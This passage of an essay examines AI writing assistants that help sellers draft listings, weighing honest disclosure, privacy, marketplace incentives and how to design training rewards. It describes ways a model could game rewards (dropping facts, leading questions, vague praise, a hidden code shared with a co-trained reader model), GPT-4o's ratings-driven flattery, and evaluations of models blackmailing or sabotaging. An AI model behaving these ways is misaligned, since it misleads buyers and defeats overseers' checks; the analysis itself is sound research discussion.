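> This is a city bicycle with 21 gears, about five years old. The chain slips a bit on steep hills, and I think the gears are worn. A shop replaced the brakes this spring. I've kept it outdoors in winter, and the frame has some scratches. I haven't checked whether the wheels run straight.

The bicycle's owner wants the listing to sound better. The assistant can mention the new brakes first and suggest that the bicycle would suit someone with a flat ride to work, which helps the sale by finding a buyer who minds the fault least. It keeps "slips a bit on steep hills" and "I think", from which the buyer can tell that no mechanic has looked at the gears. This follows OpenAI's existing rule for editing, which is to change nothing the user didn't ask to change.

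**Leaving gaps visible.** An ordinary tool might have written that the wheels were in good condition, as they are on most bicycles. OpenAI tells its models to leave out inessential details they are unsure of. That is better than guessing, but a buyer skimming thirty listings may not notice that this one doesn't mention the wheels. The last sentence of the draft makes the gap hard to miss.

The assistant would have to refuse to invent experience. Suppose the owner now asks for a line about touring France on the bicycle, because people like a story. The assistant asks where they went, and the owner says, "Nowhere, just make something up." The assistant declines and offers to describe the rides the owner really took. Under the same rule, Rytr would have had to ask whether the customer had a dog before writing the dog shampoo review.

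**Showing what each claim rests on.** Next to the listing, the buyer sees:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 21 gears | Seller's statement, matches the manufacturer's data |
| Scratches on the frame | Photo |
| Chain slips on steep hills | Seller's answer |
| Brakes replaced this spring | Seller's answer, no receipt |
| Wheels | Seller hasn't checked |

This separates what the seller knows from what the AI could have written about any bicycle of this model, which a label saying "written with AI" doesn't do. It doesn't prove that the answers are true, but a buyer who cares about the brakes knows to ask for the receipt.

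### Would owners tell the truth?

The owner in this example was unusually frank. In the earlier calculation, listings generated from photos carried 0.11 bits of information about worn gears. If four in five owners of worn gears admitted the wear when asked, and everyone else said the gears were fine, the listings would carry 0.61 bits, as much as listings written by careful owners themselves. If only half admitted it, the listings would carry 0.31 bits, nearly three times as much as those generated from photos alone.

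A direct question may make people more honest. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, people could earn more by having a machine misreport die rolls for them. They asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a general goal than when they had to spell out what it should do. "Write me a nice ad" is a general goal. An owner who has to answer a question about slipping gears must lie personally to get a false listing. The answer also gives the buyer a stronger case for a refund than a vague listing would.

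However, selling a bicycle isn't much like reporting a die roll, and some owners will lie anyway. Köbis and colleagues also found that AI models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did, so an assistant can't rely only on the seller to be honest.

### What the seller may keep back

A buyer would also like to know that the owner has lost their job and would accept $80. This is private information in both the economist's sense and the ordinary one. The assistant shouldn't ask for it or reveal it, because it concerns the owner's bargaining position, not the bicycle's condition. Informing the reader as fully as possible therefore can't be the assistant's only aim. The assistant also shouldn't ask about or reveal a job applicant's illness or pregnancy, which many countries' laws keep out of hiring decisions.

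Worn gears are a harder case, because they affect what the buyer is paying for. Suppose the owner reads the draft and says, "Leave out the gears." One reasonable policy is for the assistant to agree but also drop "works well", which it now knows would be misleading. The listing would then contain nothing untrue, and the owner would have decided what to publish. But if a fault could injure someone, as a cracked fork could, the assistant should refuse to write a listing that omits it.

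Even if the owner can decline to answer, a question that everyone gets puts pressure on them. Buyers tend to treat silence as bad news when they know that the seller could easily have spoken. Suppose a marketplace asks 100 owners about their gears and publishes the answers, or the fact that there was none:

| | Sound gears | Worn gears |
|---|---|---|
| Owner says the gears are fine | 45 | 10 |
| Owner says the gears are worn | 0 | 25 |
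| Owner doesn't answer | 5 | 15 |

Three-quarters of the owners who don't answer have worn gears, so buyers should deduct $67.50 from what they would pay for a sound bicycle, compared with $45 if they had no information. The five owners of sound bicycles who didn't answer, perhaps because they were in a hurry, are each $22.50 worse off because of the question. Owners who say their gears are fine face a deduction of about $16, since some of them are lying.

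This seems a reasonable burden when the question is about gears, because answering takes a few seconds. It would not be reasonable for a question about an applicant's health, since a refusal would reveal much of what the question was meant to find out. Letting people decline isn't enough to protect that kind of privacy, so the assistant has to avoid asking anyone about their health.

Some owners don't know whether their gears are worn. A "don't know" button helps them only until owners who do know start pressing it to hide worn gears. The assistant could instead suggest a two-minute test, such as riding up a hill in a high gear, which would leave owners with less excuse for not knowing.

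### Competing with a flattering assistant

An owner who dislikes these questions can use another chatbot. Suppose buyers value a bicycle at $200 if its gears are sound and $110 if they are worn. Suppose also that a flattering assistant describes every bicycle's gears as excellent. If buyers can't tell which assistant wrote a listing, owners with worn gears will choose the flattering one. Buyers then see praise for the gears in every listing and offer the average of $155. Owners with worn gears get $45 more than if they had told the truth, and owners with sound gears get $45 less.

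If buyers can see which listings come from an assistant that asks about faults, owners of sound bicycles will use that assistant and get $200. Buyers will conclude that anyone who avoided it probably has worn gears and offer $110, so owners of worn bicycles will no longer gain from a flattering listing. This assumes that owners answer truthfully, which a refund for false answers would encourage.

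It is hard to show buyers that an assistant really asked about defects, because a seller can tell any chatbot to add a sentence saying it did. The marketplace would have to ask the questions itself and show the answers outside the text that the seller controls. eBay and Xianyu could do this, since they already run their own listing tools. It is less clear that they would want to, because a marketplace that earns a commission may prefer vague listings that sell, at least until buyers start returning items. Vendors of data tools have a similar reason to leave out the sentence about accuracy that restrained Gemini sellers.

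### What to reward in training

Even a willing developer has to train the model to behave this way. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Model Spec is partly a target and that its models don't yet follow it perfectly. One obstacle is that developers learn what works from users' ratings, and the user who asks for a listing is the seller.

Training on user ratings can make a model depart from its developer's written rules. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the model became excessively flattering, which the Model Spec discourages. *SpecEval* (2025) cites this as evidence of the gap between developers' specifications and their models. Those users saw the flattery themselves and could complain about it, but a buyer misled by a model's flattering description of a bicycle doesn't get to rate that description.

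Immorlica and colleagues describe a related problem with AI advisers. If developers reward an adviser for seeming helpful during the conversation, it may overemphasise a product's unexpectedly good or bad features. In one example they construct, a rational user gains nothing from such an adviser, even though everything it says is accurate. One remedy they mention is to judge satisfaction only after the user has acted on the advice. This makes sense for a buyer's adviser but does little for a seller's assistant, because an owner who sold a bicycle worth $110 for $200 will still be pleased a month later unless the buyer returns it.

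The alternatives are to reward the model for the accuracy of the reader's beliefs or for staying close to what the user told it. Suppose the owner has told the model that the bicycle has 21 gears, the chain slips, the brakes are fairly new and the bicycle stays outdoors in winter. The table compares three drafts, assuming that buyers believe what they read and know that half of used bicycles have worn gears.

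| Draft | What a buyer pays | Squared error in the estimated chance of wear | Invented claims | Facts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "21 gears, recent brakes, smooth shifting, always well maintained" | $200 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "City bicycle with 21 gears" | $155 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| All four facts | $110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward based on price, or on the owner's delight at the price, ranks the drafts in exactly the wrong order.

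#### Rewarding the reader's accuracy

If the developer rewards accuracy, the full account scores highest. To do this, the developer needs to know the truth about each item, so it has to inspect real bicycles or invent sellers whose facts it controls. It also needs readers, and using people for millions of training examples would be slow and expensive.

If the reader is another AI model trained alongside the assistant, the two could develop a code. The assistant might write "city bicycle" when the gears are sound and "urban bicycle" when they are worn. The reader would score perfectly, but human buyers would learn nothing about the gears. Using a reader that doesn't learn from the assistant would make such a code harder to develop, and tests with people would catch it.

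The assistant could also score well by writing "gears probably worn" about every old bicycle without asking the seller. To prevent this, the developer could reward the assistant only for how much its description improves on what a reader would guess from the photos and the model name.

Finally, the reward depends on which facts the developer asks readers about. If the questions cover only the gears, the assistant may neglect the wheels. If they cover everything, including the lowest price the owner would accept, the assistant learns to reveal information the owner is entitled to keep private.

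#### Rewarding support in the user's input

A developer can check whether a listing's claims are supported by comparing the listing with the conversation, without inspecting the item. Tang and colleagues counted unsupported claims this way, using an AI model to mark which of the twelve fields each description promised. A judge model from another company made the same decision in 97% of cases for Amazon tools and 99% for Instagram tools. This check would be harder for used goods such as bicycles, because nobody has a complete list of their possible defects.

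The second draft in the table shows the simplest way to game this reward. It invents nothing, so a model that loses points only for unsupported claims would do as well with it as with the full account. The score therefore has to count dropped facts too:

score = −(invented claims) − (relevant facts dropped)

The drafts then score −4, −3 and 0. The definition of "relevant" has to exclude the owner's lost job, so someone still needs to decide what a buyer is entitled to know.

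A model could also avoid questions that would reveal faults, because it can't omit a fact that the owner never mentioned. Or it could prompt the owner with "Shall I say the gears shift smoothly?" and count a "sure" as support for the claim. To prevent both, the developer would have to score the model's questions as well as its text, using simulated owners whose bicycles have known faults.

Vague praise is another loophole. Tang and colleagues' judge ignored phrases such as "all product data", which was sensible for measuring claims about specific fields. But a model trained against such a judge could learn to write "runs beautifully", which misleads the buyer without being counted.

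For everyday training, rewarding the assistant for claims supported by the owner's input seems more practical than rewarding accuracy, with inspected items and human readers as an occasional check. Neither reward detects an owner who lies to the assistant. Rewarding accuracy would at least penalise the false listing, although the assistant may have had no way of knowing it was false.

### Would the training carry over?

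A developer can't train a model on every kind of listing, letter and review, so the habit of disclosing has to spread from the training examples to other cases. The best evidence on this comes from tests of more dramatic misconduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested older Claude models on fictional scenarios in which the AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of one.

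| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice contained no scenarios like those in the test, yet matching its effect with similar scenarios took 28 times as much training. The advice also did best on a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than only showing it good behaviour.

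Training on advice about small ethical dilemmas, such as whether a bicycle's owner should mention worn gears, might suit a disclosure assistant. A model trained only on thousands of honest bicycle listings might learn to mention slipping chains but still invent two years of experience for a job applicant. A model that had practised explaining to sellers and applicants what their readers rely on might write more honestly for both.

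That is a guess, because none of these tests involved selling anything. Blackmail is plainly wrong, and few users ask for it. Leaving out a fault is a milder wrong, and many sellers would welcome it. Training on their ratings could therefore keep pushing the model back towards leaving faults out.

The reasons a model learns for being honest may also matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. The same honest listings might teach one model that buyers deserve the truth and another that complaints are bad for business. The two would behave alike except with buyers who had no way to complain, whom the second model might mislead.

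Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training generalises further than other training, but not that it generalises to every context. A developer who wants an assistant to write honest listings should therefore test it on that task.

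Tang and colleagues suggest a test in which a model gets accurate information about a product, a reason to overstate it, and instructions that don't mention honesty. The tester then counts the claims that contradict the information. In their markets, this count was an early warning sign. In every market where buyers ended up choosing almost at random, it rose within the first three rewrites above the highest level reached in any market with a milder outcome.

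The test also has the advantage of using only the input and the finished text. Lindsey reports growing concern that developers will catch fewer problems by reading models' written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The test can show that a listing has left out the gears without any record of what the model was thinking.

### What honest text can't restore

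An assistant for honest disclosure addresses the omission and invention of facts, but it does much less to reveal the ability or effort that AI-written text masks. Suppose it interviews a freelancer before drafting a proposal and learns that they fixed the same checkout bug for a florist last year. The proposal then contains a fact that the employer can check with the florist. But even if the proposal is well tailored, it doesn't show that the freelancer read the job post carefully, because the assistant read the post and chose the questions.

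A platform could try to restore the lost signal. On Freelancer.com, the time freelancers spent on a proposal, which employers couldn't see, still predicted good work after ChatGPT's release. If the platform displayed that time, freelancers could inflate it by leaving the page open, and it would soon depend more on who had thought of doing this than on who cared about the job. Frankel and Kartik describe this gaming problem.

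An assistant might preserve more information about a freelancer's experience by showing the employer their answers in their own words instead of a polished paragraph. Someone who has debugged many checkouts will probably answer "What would you look at first?" differently from someone who hasn't, and the answer might reveal that experience. An expert who writes poor English could answer in their own language, with a translation beside it. But a novice can paste the question into a second chatbot and copy the reply. The employer can only know who is answering by watching them do it, as in a supervised trial, and an honest assistant can do no more than tell the employer this.
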